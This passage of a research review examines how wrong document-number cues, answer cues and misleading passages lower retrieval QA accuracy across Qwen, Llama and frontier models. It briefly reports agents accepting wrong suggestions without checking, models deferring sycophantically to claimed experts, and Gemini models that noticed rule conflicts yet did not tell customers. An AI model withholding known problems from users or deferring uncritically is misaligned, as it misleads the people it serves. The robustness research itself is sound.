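The structural account also depends on NeoQA's questions being parallel, and many are not. Its time-span questions are parallel, but Glockner and colleagues built its multi-hop questions around a linking person or thing. One asks what the author of a piece associated with the hashtag #SourcingScandal questioned about a certification program. To answer it, a model has to learn that Selvia Renek wrote the piece, then find out what she questioned. Zhang and colleagues print two NeoQA questions as examples, and the second, about the security audit of the Viroscope app, also requires linked steps.

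Of the 1,157 answerable questions in Glockner and colleagues' tests, 625 (54%) are multi-hop and 532 are time-span. Zhang and colleagues don't give the mix in their 402 questions. If it is similar, about 217 are multi-hop, and a loss on those alone should still show in the overall score. Qwen2.5-14B answered 76.3% of the multi-hop questions correctly in Glockner and colleagues' tests. If a wrong cue made it lose a third of those correct answers, as on some Wikipedia questions, its overall accuracy would fall by about 14 points, but there was no such drop.

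A defender of the structural account could reply that NeoQA's questions don't force a model to complete every step of the chain. Trivedi and colleagues calculate that a model that completes each step correctly with probability *p* completes *k* steps with probability at most *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. But it might also guess the last step without the earlier ones, with a probability *r* that doesn't shrink as the chain gets longer. They therefore built MuSiQue so that *r* would be smaller than *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. NeoQA had no comparable filter, and models often gave the expected answer even after Glockner and colleagues had removed the linking article.

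The effect of a loose chain is easy to estimate. Let *p* now be the probability of finding each document, and *r* the probability of answering correctly from the second document alone:

$$A=p^2+r\,p(1-p)$$

If a wrong cue lowers *p* from 0.8 to 0.6, a strict chain with *r* = 0 loses 44% of its correct answers. A looser chain with *r* = 0.8 loses 28%, as its accuracy falls from 76.8% to 55.2%. That loss is smaller but would still be obvious.

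MuSiQue isn't perfectly strict either. One question asks who wrote "Turn Me On", as performed by the singer of "Happy Pills", and it has a gold document titled "Turn Me On". A model could find the songwriter on that page without learning that the singer is Norah Jones.

Wrong cues lowered accuracy by up to 25 points on the 2024 single-document questions, which had no multi-hop chain, so a chain can at most make a wrong cue more harmful. If it did, wrong cues should lower accuracy more on questions with longer chains, but Qwen2.5-14B lost about as much on four-hop questions as on three-hop ones.

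MuSiQue's longer questions allow a better test, because not all of them are straight chains. One question is when the first McDonald's opened in the country where Horndean is, but it describes McDonald's only as the establishment that gave McDonaldization its name. A model can identify the restaurant and the country in either order before it looks for the date. Another question is what currency is used where Billy Giles died, which a model has to work out in order, from Belfast to Northern Ireland to the pound. Both questions have three steps and come from the same set. Zhang and colleagues report all three-hop questions together, but if the structural account is right, separating the two shapes should show a smaller loss on the branched questions.

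### Distractors from the same story

In the main NeoQA runs, all 18 articles concern the same storyline, so an article that a cue wrongly names may still contain useful background, or at least keep the model on the right subject. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this similarity was also hiding position bias, so they replaced the sixteen distractors with articles from random timelines and reran the Spread test on Qwen2.5-7B. The figures are percentages, with the change from the no-cue result in parentheses.

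| Condition | Evidence at the beginning | Evidence in the middle | Evidence in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 62.29 | 58.76 | 58.46 |
| Correct cue | 62.84 (+0.55) | 62.59 (+3.83) | 62.19 (+3.73) |
| Wrong cue | 62.24 (−0.05) | 60.47 (+1.71) | 61.84 (+3.38) |

When the distractors came from unrelated stories, accuracy without a cue was 5 to 11 points higher than with distractors from the same story, and the model now did best with evidence at the beginning. The wrong cue still did not meaningfully lower accuracy. With evidence at the beginning, the model gave one fewer correct answer out of 2,010. If related distractors had been the reason the model resisted the wrong cue, a cue naming an article from an unrelated story should have lowered its accuracy.

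Correct cues closed the gap between the beginning and the tail, which Zhang and colleagues take as confirmation that steering attention works on parallel questions too. But the wrong cue reduced the gap from 3.83 points to 0.40, slightly more than the correct cue did. With evidence in the tail, every wrong cue pointed to the beginning or the middle, so steering can't explain the wrong cue's gain of 3.38 points. Most of the correct cue's benefit at that placement must come from something both cues share.

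Distractors that resemble the evidence could instead make a wrong cue more harmful, because the cue would point the model to a plausible wrong answer. According to *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026), MuSiQue's distractors are harder to tell apart from the evidence than random paragraphs. Even without a cue, accuracy depends on how distracting a passage is. When Amiraz and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a gold passage and one distractor, accuracy was 80.1% with a weakly distracting passage and 73.9% with a strongly distracting one, compared with 80.6% for the gold passage alone.

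This would not explain why wrong cues were harmless on NeoQA when the distractors came from the same story, since those are also hard to rule out. MuSiQue's distractors are not all hard to rule out, either. Of the two that Zhang and colleagues print, one is about the Minsk region, for the question about Lloyd Dane, and the other is about birth control, for the question about Norah Jones.

The experiment also used a model that wrong cues hardly affect in any setting. Qwen2.5-14B would have been more informative. The reverse experiment, pairing MuSiQue questions with random distractors to see whether the losses shrink, is also missing. Researchers could also sort the distractors by strength, using the measure from Amiraz and colleagues, and compare a cue that names two strong ones with one that names two weak ones.

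### Seven options to choose from

Zhang and colleagues note as a limitation that NeoQA's answer options may act as anchors. A model that reads "Independent security audit by a third-party firm" among the options can search the articles for an audit, regardless of where the cue points. The options also come late in the prompt, after the articles and the question, followed only by the final instructions. MuSiQue prompts have no answer options, so the model has only the question and the cue to guide it.

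The options could also help a model guess after it has missed the evidence, but guessing can't account for the whole difference. When Qwen2.5-7B had no articles and still chose an answer, it was right about 39% of the time. Suppose a wrong cue made the model miss the evidence for a third of the questions it would otherwise get right, and it guessed on all of them with the same 39% accuracy. It would still lose about a fifth of its correct answers, or 10 points from a starting accuracy of 50%. The options could remove the whole loss only if they also helped the model find the evidence.

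The answer options can act as anchors only if their wording resembles something in the articles. The answer "1 year, 2 months, and 28 days" appears in no article, so the model has to calculate it from two dates. So if the options act as anchors, they should protect accuracy more on multi-hop questions than on time-span ones. If the structure of the questions explains the difference, the opposite should hold, because multi-hop questions are chained and time-span questions are parallel. Zhang and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations by splitting their existing results by question type.

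The answer format also affects scoring. Wrong cues can make replies longer, which may lower scores under exact match but not on NeoQA, where only the option number on the last line counts. On MuSiQue, this effect accounts for at most roughly 7 points, which is too little to explain the largest losses there.

The NeoQA format also lets the model compare the articles before it answers, whereas a MuSiQue reply starts with a true-or-false statement about whether the question is answerable. Comparing the articles first might protect a model from a wrong cue. But longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. When Glockner and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B to reason step by step, its accuracy fell from 67.5% to 63.4% on multi-hop questions and from 42.9% to 38.9% on time-span questions. They gave it no cues, so the effect on a misled model could be different.

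### Articles without numbers

The 2024 cues worked only if they named a label in the prompt. MuSiQue's documents have such labels, but the articles in the published NeoQA templates have none, so a model might have to count them. The templates also don't use the word "document", which appears in the cue.

Zhang and colleagues don't propose this explanation, which is inferred from the templates. The templates are incomplete, since they also have no place for the cue, which the researchers must have added somewhere. Their program may have added numbers in the same way, and the released code would show whether it did.

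News articles are also long, which would make counting harder. Glockner and colleagues' longest prompts had up to 120 articles and about 45,000 tokens, or roughly 380 tokens per article, so 18 articles would take up nearly 7,000 tokens.

The best argument against missing labels as the explanation is that correct cues significantly raised accuracy in 26 of the 36 NeoQA comparisons that Zhang and colleagues tested. However, these tests compared a correct cue with no cue, and a cue could help for reasons unrelated to its numbers. Comparing a correct cue with a wrong one avoids this problem because they differ only in their numbers.

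On 2Wiki's compositional questions, with evidence split between buckets, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 11 to 14 points higher with a correct cue than with a wholly wrong one. On NeoQA's news questions, with both gold articles in one bucket, the average advantage was only 0.5 points with distractors from the same story and 1.0 with unrelated ones. The model evidently used the numbers in the cue on 2Wiki. Its NeoQA results look more like a sign that it makes little use of what any cue names there than like resistance to wrong cues.

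The numbers probably had some effect, at least in other models, because models scored higher on NeoQA with half-correct cues than with wholly wrong ones, although both kinds imply equally strongly that an answer exists. Missing labels are the explanation that best fits Qwen2.5-7B's scores, but Zhang and colleagues give too few separate figures to show whether this holds for the other models.

### A cue implies that there is an answer

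A cue may also discourage refusals, because it implies that an answer exists. This could matter more on NeoQA, where both templates instruct the model to choose "Unanswerable" if the articles don't settle the question. The MuSiQue prompt also lets a model decline, but it already describes the documents as covering the answer, so the cue adds less.

This is also an inference that the published results support only indirectly. It would explain why a wrong cue raised accuracy almost as much as a correct one when the evidence was in the tail among unrelated articles.

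Fewer refusals could offset a small loss in accuracy but probably not a large one. In tests by Glockner and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B chose "Unanswerable" for only 26.7% of multi-hop and 23.1% of time-span questions when the evidence was incomplete. It presumably did so less often when the evidence was complete. If a cue turned some of those refusals into correct answers, accuracy could rise by the 2 or 3 points seen in the tail. Qwen2.5-14B refused more often when the evidence was incomplete, at 44.9% and 41.0%, so a cue could turn more of its refusals into correct answers. But to hide the loss of a third of the model's correct answers, those gains would have to add about 20 points to accuracy and nearly equal the loss.

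NeoQA's unanswerable questions would directly test whether a cue persuades models that an answer exists. Glockner and colleagues used 4,802 cases in which "Unanswerable" is the right choice, because an article is missing or the question contains an error. If the cue does persuade models, adding it to these prompts should make them choose "Unanswerable" less often. That would also be a practical problem, since a search system can't determine in advance which questions can be answered from its documents.

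### Testing structure with comparison questions

With 2Wiki, researchers can change the structure of the questions while keeping the source, labels, prompt and scoring the same. Besides the chained questions that Zhang and colleagues used, it has comparison questions, such as "Who lived longer, Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins?" The two men have separate Wikipedia pages, and a model can look up their dates in either order.

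Ho and colleagues generated the comparison and compositional questions from templates, gave both types two gold paragraphs, and chose the distractors for both by the same rule. A search program found the 50 Wikipedia paragraphs most similar to the question, from which they kept eight about the same kind of thing as the gold paragraphs. Researchers could therefore test both types in the same 18-document prompt format, with the same cues. Qwen2.5-14B would be a good model to use because wrong cues clearly lowered its accuracy on compositional questions.

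If structure is the cause, a wrong cue should lower accuracy much less on the comparison questions than on the compositional ones. If the cause is the origin of the text, the missing labels or the instructions about unanswerable questions, accuracy should fall about equally on both types, because these features are the same for both. A sample of 2,685 questions per type, the number of compositional questions in the cue study, would be large enough, since the standard error for each type would be about 0.9 points even if a fifth of the results flipped.

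Guessing would complicate the comparison. A model that knows nothing about Haecker or Watkins can still name the right man half the time, and many other comparison questions have a yes-or-no answer. If the model finds the evidence for a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

$$A=k+\frac{1-k}{2}$$

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% would then mean that *k* had fallen from 60% to 40%. The cue would have made the model lose a third of the answers it had evidence for, although its accuracy fell by only an eighth. The correction fails if the model sometimes refuses to answer. It would be safer to ask when each man was born and died, and count a reply as correct only if all the dates are right. The question would still be parallel, but a guess would almost never be correct. The scoring program would have to treat "April 9, 1945" and "9 April 1945" as the same date.

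A remaining difference is that a comparison question names the subjects of both gold documents, while a compositional question usually names only one. If comparison questions were more resilient, it could be because a model can find both pages by their titles. Researchers could check this by separating out chained questions that name both pages, like the one about "Turn Me On". If wrong cues also did little harm on those questions, the names would matter more than the order of the steps.

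If the comparison questions suffered as much as the compositional ones, the structural account would be wrong, at least for that model. Researchers could then look for the cause by changing the NeoQA prompts one feature at a time:

| Change to the NeoQA prompt | Possible cause it tests | Expected result if that is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Print "Document 1" to "Document 18" above the articles | missing labels | wrong cues lower accuracy, and correct cues help more |
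| Remove the options and ask for a written answer | answer options | wrong cues lower accuracy |
| Replace the cue with "The answer is in these documents" | the implication that an answer exists | accuracy rises about as much as under a wrong cue |

Printing the numbers would be the easiest change, and none of these runs would need much computing power. Zhang and colleagues report that one pass through the full question set took about half an hour on two consumer graphics cards.

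## Model size, obedience and thinking before answering

The same wrong cue affects some models much more than others. On 2Wiki's compositional questions, with evidence at the beginning, the cue made Ministral-8B lose 4% of its correct answers, Llama-3.1-8B 6%, Qwen2.5-7B 10%, Qwen3-8B 13% and Qwen2.5-14B 33%. The largest model lost the most, but the other four are nearly the same size and their losses ranged from 4% to 13%.

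### Larger models of one family

The effect of size is easiest to judge within one model family. The table shows the share of correct answers that each Qwen2.5 model lost when given a wrong cue, calculated from the accuracies Zhang and colleagues published.

| Model and questions | Evidence at the beginning | Evidence in the middle | Evidence in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2Wiki compositional | 10% | 16% | 11% |
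| Qwen2.5-14B, 2Wiki compositional | 33% | 25% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MuSiQue | 50% | 34% | 12% |

The study's tables allow 16 comparisons between the 7B and 14B models on the same Wikipedia questions with wholly wrong cues. In all 16, the 14B model lost a larger share of its correct answers. On three- and four-hop MuSiQue questions, for example, it lost 34% to 40%, while the 7B model lost 6% to 33%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even though the comparisons reuse questions.

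Size may still be only an indirect cause. The 7B model answers fewer questions correctly, presumably the easier ones, and a wrong cue may do less harm on an easy question. Comparing the two models only on questions that both answer correctly without a cue would show how much question difficulty matters.

The effect of going from 14 to 32 billion parameters is less certain because the questions differ. Qwen2.5-14B already lost 40% on three-hop MuSiQue questions with the last document in the middle, so part of the rise from a third to a half may come from the switch to MuSiQue rather than from model size. With evidence in the tail, the 32B model lost a smaller share than the 14B model. Zhang and colleagues also ran the 32B model in a quantised version, which stores weights as 8-bit numbers to save memory, with no full-precision run for comparison. The results suggest, but don't prove, that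 larger Qwen2.5 models obey a wrong cue more.

Research on other kinds of misleading text gives this idea some support. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models worked examples that followed a false scientific rule, then asked for the real answer. Only the wording, such as a mention of a personal theory, showed that the rule did not apply. From the smallest Qwen3 model tested (0.6 billion parameters) to the largest (14 billion), accuracy on an ordinary test of learning from examples rose from 44.85% to 72.25%. Yet among answers that matched either the real or the false rule, the share that matched the real one fell slightly, from 27.58% to 24.12%. The largest model was evidently no better at resisting the false rule, despite being much better at learning from examples. On the false-rule test, frontier models varied widely, from 13.56% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 55.08%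 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

*DECEPTICON* (2025) tested a situation closer to everyday use, web pages designed to manipulate visitors. It compared four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a version of Qwen2.5 that also processes images, and found that increasing the size from 3 to 72 billion parameters gave no protection.

*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted errors in models' reasoning and found the opposite trend for arithmetic errors. Resistance to them rose from about 0.4 among the smallest models to between 0.8 and 0.9 above 500 billion parameters. Resistance to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, started high and barely changed with size. A model can check a wrong cue against the documents, just as it can check arithmetic, so large models might do better than the Qwen2.5 results suggest if they actually check.

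The trend could also reverse. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that robustness to pressure from a claimed authority was much lower in several medium-sized models but recovered in some larger ones. Zhang and colleagues tested no models with 70 billion parameters or more, so their results can't show whether robustness to attention cues recovers in the same way.

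### Does obedience cause the harm?

If larger models follow instructions better, good instruction following might be what makes a wrong cue harmful. The models that gain most from correct cues should then lose most from wrong ones. These are the changes in percentage points on 2Wiki's compositional questions, averaged over the three placements in the Spread test:

| Model | Gain from a correct cue | Loss from a wrong cue | Gap between correct and wrong |
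|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5 | 2.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.4 | 9.3 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.9 | 4.9 | 8.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 3.6 | 2.4 | 6.0 |

Llama gained the most from correct cues and lost the least from wrong ones, which counts against a simple link between the two effects. Zhang and colleagues call it the most instruction-sensitive of their models because its replies to MuSiQue questions became much longer under wrong cues. In 2024, by contrast, Llama-2-chat both gained and lost the most.

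However, gains and losses are imperfect measures of obedience. Qwen2.5-14B already finds most of the evidence, so it has little to gain from a correct cue and a lot to lose from a wrong one. Llama may refuse less often when given any cue, which would inflate its gain from correct cues and hide part of its loss from wrong ones. If this effect added 4 points, naming the right documents would itself raise Llama's score by about 6 points, and naming the wrong ones would lower it by nearly 6.

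The last column of the table avoids this problem by comparing the two kinds of cue directly. By that measure, Llama responds to the numbers about as strongly as Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-14B responds most. Qwen2.5-32B has an even larger gap of 22.4 points, but that was measured on MuSiQue. Obedience and harm seem to grow together within the Qwen2.5 family. The link is weak across families, since Qwen3-8B has a smaller gap than Llama but loses almost three times as much.

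Instruction tuning trains a base model, which only continues text, to follow requests. If obedience were the main cause of the harm, this training should make models easier to mislead. But in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), the tuned model resisted pressure towards a wrong answer better than its base model in 17 of 23 pairs. In the test by Li and colleagues, larger Qwen3 models were slightly easier to mislead, but these were base models, so instruction tuning can't have caused that trend. Neither test used attention cues, but both suggest that learning to follow requests doesn't automatically make a model easier to mislead.

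A few years ago, researchers worried that models paid too little attention to instructions. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) asked people and models the same yes-or-no questions, with instructions that did not fit the expected task. One item stated that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female a doe, then asked whether this passage shared many words with the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". The correct answer is yes, but someone who ignored the question and judged whether the sentence follows from the passage would answer no.

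People generally followed the instruction. Two models with 11 billion parameters, T0++ and Flan-T5, often ignored it and judged whether the sentence followed, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4 behaved more like people, but not consistently, and it always ignored the instruction to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. Following instructions more closely was an improvement in this experiment, but it lowers accuracy when an attention cue is wrong.

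### Thinking on and off

With thinking on, Qwen3-8B writes out a long chain of reasoning before its reply, and with thinking off, it replies directly. Zhang and colleagues report that under wrong cues the thinking mode kept "high accuracy with low variance", while standard models passively followed the cue. The comparison is useful because both modes use the same weights, but it covers only one small model, and the accuracies under wrong cues appear only in charts.

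In the Spread test on NeoQA, the model wrote about six times as many tokens with thinking on, an average of 1,485 per question compared with 243 with it off. A full run took roughly three hours instead of half an hour. NeoQA contains the news questions, where wrong cues did little harm with thinking on or off. The increase in tokens could be greater on MuSiQue, where thinking would be more useful, because the prompt asks for a short formatted reply.

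Zhang and colleagues describe the reasoning as a "verification filter" in which the model checks the cue before relying on it. This is an interpretation, since they don't report how often the model mentions or rejects the named documents in its reasoning. Thinking could also help without such a check. The model may copy facts from the gold documents into its reasoning, which puts the evidence right next to the answer and leaves the cue thousands of tokens earlier.

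The results for correct cues partly support the interpretation that thinking helps a model filter cues, using correct ones and resisting wrong ones. On MuSiQue, a correct cue raised accuracy by 2.6 to 5.3 points with thinking on and by 3.0 to 8.6 points with it off, so models did not simply ignore cues when thinking. However, part of the gain could come from the cue implying that an answer exists.

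Thinking seems to help mainly with finding the evidence. When the prompt contained just the two gold documents, thinking raised MuSiQue accuracy only from 42.46% to 44.70%. According to the study's main text, the thinking mode did at least as well with all 18 documents as with those two. The appendix is less clear, because it also lists this mode among those that lost accuracy on MuSiQue when distractors were present.

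Other tests show that thinking doesn't always protect a model. In *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026), models had to ignore stray instructions in the prompt's reference text. Thinking made the dense Qwen3 models, which use all their parameters for every token, worse at this. These models have up to about 32 billion parameters and include Qwen3-8B. Thinking helped the larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. With thinking off, larger Qwen3 models resisted stray instructions less than smaller ones.

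Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, added true but irrelevant details to 506 images. This lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and by 4.0 for its thinking version. Five reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 8.1 to 12.8 points, while the original lost 6.3. GPT-5 lost 3.6. The models often cited the irrelevant details in their reasoning as evidence for a wrong answer. Long reasoning can therefore build on a mistake as well as correct one, and how a model uses its first impression may matter more than how much it writes.

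*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about how models judge sources. It tested three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B with thinking on and off. In both modes, the models treated sources with impossible statistics almost the same as sources with valid ones. Reasoning didn't correct this weakness, which was present before the reasoning began.

### Wrong directions for newer models

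None of these studies gave a frontier model the wrong document numbers. The closest large test is *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, which covers several frontier models of 2026. *XYEval* adds a plausible but wrong suggestion to tasks for agents, which are models that work in steps and use tools. In the two sets of SWE-bench software tasks below, the suggestion pointed to a wrong file, a wrong change or a wrong cause of the bug. In MCP-Atlas, which tests tool use, it could name a wrong tool or a wrong search direction. The scores are percentages, with the relative change in parentheses.

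| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0 → 75.5 (−16.1%) | 71.0 → 59.5 (−16.2%) | 80.0 → 75.2 (−6.0%) |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 → 64.0 (−20.5%) | 57.5 → 48.0 (−16.5%) | 77.8 → 61.8 (−20.6%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2 → 68.8 (−10.9%) | 53.8 → 37.2 (−30.8%) | 79.6 → 58.8 (−26.2%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0 → 70.8 (−9.2%) | 53.8 → 42.8 (−20.3%) | 83.0 → 68.1 (−18.0%) |
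| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8 → 71.4 (−10.5%) | 61.5 → 63.0 (+2.4%) | 66.9 → 55.0 (−17.8%) |

Bad directions also hurt frontier models, though their losses were mostly smaller than the half that Qwen2.5-32B lost at worst. The two tests are hard to compare. Most of the suggestions given to the frontier models were written to be convincing by a program that had seen the correct solution, whereas Zhang and colleagues chose their wrong numbers by position alone. This probably made the suggestions harder to resist, but an agent can also run tests and discover that its fix doesn't work. Agents that Wu and colleagues told always to follow the wrong suggestion still solved 50.2% to 60.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The table also doesn't separate wrong files from wrong causes, so the effect of a wrong location alone is unknown.

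The agents' records show little sign of extra checking. The number of steps per task hardly changed when the suggestion was wrong. As judged by another language model, compliance was concentrated in the failed attempts and usually began early. The most common kind of compliance was accepting the suggestion without evaluating it, which made up 53.5% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.3% for GPT 5.5.

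A model can also identify a problem without acting on it. In simulated customer-service conversations, the Gemini models' reasoning identified a flaw or a conflict with the rules 92.1% of the time. But in 23% to 34% of those conversations, depending on the model, they never told the customer.

Even a correct pointer sometimes brings almost no benefit. In *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* (2026), agents received the exact list of files that the correct fix had changed. Claude Code's success rate rose only from 38.6% to 39.9%, because the list turned 120 failures into successes but also 113 successes into failures, more than half of the tasks it had solved without the list. One reason given is that an agent may take such a list as an order to edit something. An accurate cue can therefore do harm if the agent follows it too readily.

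With images, the nearest equivalent is a mark that singles out one answer option. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, marked a wrong option in pictures of coloured polygons, using only questions that the model had answered correctly without marks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the marked option in 44 of 50 cases, but the newer Qwen3.5-9B did so in only 8 of 48. In 26 of the 40 cases where Qwen3.5-9B did not choose the marked option, its explanation mentioned the mark, so it had evidently registered the mark without following it. When a sentence in the prompt endorsed the same wrong option, Qwen3.5-9B chose that option in 24 of the 48 cases.

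## Wrong cues that name an answer, and attempts to make models resist them

Researchers have studied answer cues, such as "The correct answer is D", far more than attention cues. The effect of an answer cue is also easier to measure. If a model switches to the wrong option the cue names, the cue is the likely reason, whereas a wrong attention cue can lead to any wrong answer or to a refusal. Work on answer cues has therefore made more progress in explaining when models resist and whether training helps. Its results apply only partly to attention cues, because a model can copy the answer from an answer cue but still has to read the document an attention cue points to.

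### Who the answer comes from

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested whether the source of a wrong answer matters. They gave four models, all answering without extended reasoning, 5,000 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 each in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Each model answered each question first without a cue and then with an added sentence such as "A subject expert chose option X". X was the same wrong option in every misleading version of a question.

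Their main measure, here called the adoption rate, covers only questions that the model first answered correctly:

$$\text{adoption rate}=\frac{\text{right without the cue, and the named wrong option with it}}{\text{right without the cue, and any valid reply with it}}$$

The restriction matters because a model might have chosen the named option without the cue. Across the four sources tested, GPT-5.4 chose the named option in 21.4% of its valid replies, but its adoption rate was 10.1%. A correct first answer can still be a lucky guess, so a changed answer doesn't always mean that the model abandoned something it knew.

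Over all models and languages, the adoption rate was 41.1% when the source was an expert and 12.5% when it was a majority of people. The models differed a good deal (figures in percent):

| Model | Expert | Majority | Student | Another AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0 | 9.1 | 14.5 | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0 | 12.9 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0 | 20.4 | 34.7 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0 | 9.1 | 7.4 | 7.0 |

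The expert and the majority make the fairest comparison, because both "chose" the option in the English wording, while the student "guessed" it. The smallest rates may be partly ordinary variation. Ravikiran and Vohra also ran the questions with a neutral filler sentence, but they do not report how often models switched to X after it. Claude's rate over the four sources also differed by language, at 3.8% in English and 24.0% in Tamil, though the questions were not translations of each other.

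In another version, the prompt described the source as "correct N% of the time". When the stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, Gemma's adoption rate rose from 1.3% to 58.6% and Claude's from 2.6% to 20.3%, while GPT-5.4's barely changed. Following the 90% source may be reasonable, because the models answered only 43% to 59% of the questions correctly by themselves, and a source that really was right 90% of the time would have been more accurate than any of them. Qwen's results are harder to justify, because it followed the 20% source about as often as the 90% source (27.3% and 25.9%).

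Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) did not vary the wording of their attention cue, which names no source. If models treat attention cues like cues that name an answer, "An expert found the answer in Document 3" would have a stronger effect than the same sentence about a student, whether or not the document number is right. Stating how reliable a ranking program is would also help with a model like Gemma but not with one like Qwen. Both predictions are inferred from results for answer cues.

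### A bare answer and a false reason

In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) found that models resist a wrong answer less easily when the cue gives no reason for it than when it does. They took 8,627 medical questions from a benchmark that supplies a fabricated clinical claim in support of one wrong option, such as "Segment VIII is functionally integrated with the left hepatic ductal drainage system." For each question, they wrote a sentence that named the same option without any medical content, such as "The correct answer is D."

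All three models reason before they answer. R1-14B is a small open model, gpt-oss-120b is a large open model, and GPT-5.4 is a closed commercial model. The table gives the percentage of replies that chose the wrong option, with percentage accuracy in parentheses.

| Model | No cue | Fabricated claim | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 12.0 (47.4) | 62.8 (19.6) | 73.4 (13.4) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1 (66.4) | 42.6 (42.4) | 62.3 (29.5) |
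| GPT-5.4 | 5.2 (78.1) | 21.5 (65.3) | 48.6 (44.0) |

The bare answer's advantage was greatest for the strongest model, GPT-5.4. Perhaps the model had enough medical knowledge to reject many of the fabricated claims, while a bare answer included no such claims to check. Linzmayer and Elhadad do not test this explanation.

Here too the source mattered. A bare answer made GPT-5.4 choose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often when it came from an authority ("The clinical guideline states that the correct answer is B"). The increase was 53 points with no source and only 4 with a patient as the source. The other two models also gave much less weight to patients. The benchmark assigns one source to each question, so these figures come from different questions, and the patient questions contain different kinds of claims. But the kind of claim made little difference among questions with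 the same source, so the source is probably the main reason for the gap.

GPT-5.4 looks much easier to mislead here than in the test by Ravikiran and Vohra, where citing an expert's choice changed 17% of its correct answers. The two measures differ, though, because the medical figure also includes questions that the model got wrong without a cue. The wording may matter too, since "The correct answer is D" asserts that the answer is right, while "A subject expert chose option X" only reports a choice. "The answer is in Document 3 and Document 9" is also an assertion with no source or reason, like the bare answer that moved GPT-5.4 by 53 points. A wrong attention cue may not move the model as far, because it can check the cue by reading the documents, but the medical result shows that a cue can have a large effect without offering an argument.

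Linzmayer and Elhadad also checked whether the models mentioned the cue, using 1,153 questions whose cues had no source. Depending on the model, 73% to 93% of final replies did not mention the bare answer, but only 10% to 54% did not mention the fabricated claim. Among the replies that did not mention the bare answer, 61% to 88% had adopted it. The two open models mentioned the cue far more often in their written reasoning. Researchers checking whether a model filters attention cues would therefore need to read its reasoning as well as its reply.

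To find out when a hidden cue takes effect, they selected 40 pieces of reasoning in which R1-14B reached the wrong answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each one off at various points, placed the beginning after the same question without the cue, and had the model finish it 30 times. If the model still gave the wrong answer, the influence must already have been in the text it was continuing. When the cue was a fabricated claim, the probability of the wrong answer typically reached one half about 35% of the way through the reasoning. When the cue was a bare answer, this happened 72% of the way through, although the model may commit to any answer late. An attention cue should act early, since it affects which documents the model consults before it draws any conclusion, and the same method could test this guess.

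### Passages that are true but do not apply

A wrong attention cue usually points to documents that are accurate but about something else. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied how such passages mislead models when there is no cue in *MISLEADQA*. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, each with three short passages. Suppose the question is what California's minimum wage was on January 1, 2015. The sound passage gives that wage, the inapplicable passage correctly gives the wage for January 1, 2016, and the false passage gives the 2016 figure as the wage for 2015. The inapplicable and false passages support the same wrong answer, but only the false one contains an untrue statement.

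Wang and colleagues tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, with thinking switched off. To measure how passages change correct answers, they counted only questions that a model answered correctly with no passage. When the prompt included a sound passage, they also required a correct answer with that passage alone. The figures are averages in percent.

| Passages in the prompt | Outcome | Inapplicable passage | False passage |
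|---|---|---|---|
| misleading passage alone | wrong answer it supports | 29.26 | 75.38 |
| with the sound passage, both orders | wrong answer it supports | 0.91 | 21.01 |
| with the sound passage, both orders | right answer | 98.82 | 77.08 |
| sound passage first | wrong answer it supports | 0.46 | 3.91 |
| misleading passage first | wrong answer it supports | 1.36 | 38.10 |

The score of nearly 99% partly reflects the choice of questions. Each model had already answered all of them correctly with the sound passage alone, so adding the inapplicable passage lowered its score from 100% by about one point. The effect was most likely small because the two passages do not contradict each other. One is about 2015 and the other about 2016, and only the 2015 passage matches the question. A false passage also claims to be about 2015, so the model had to choose between two answers that both seemed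 to fit, and it tended to choose whichever came first.

The models could ignore an inapplicable passage without recognizing that it was inapplicable. When Wang and colleagues asked them directly about 200 of the questions, the models judged only 62.4% of the inapplicable passages correctly, yet almost none of these passages misled them once a sound passage that matched better was available. Without the sound passage, models still chose the wrong answer on 20.3% of the questions where they had correctly judged the passage inapplicable. OLMo-2-13B inflates these averages. The inapplicable passage alone misled it on 72.8% of questions, compared with an average of 20.6% for the other five models.

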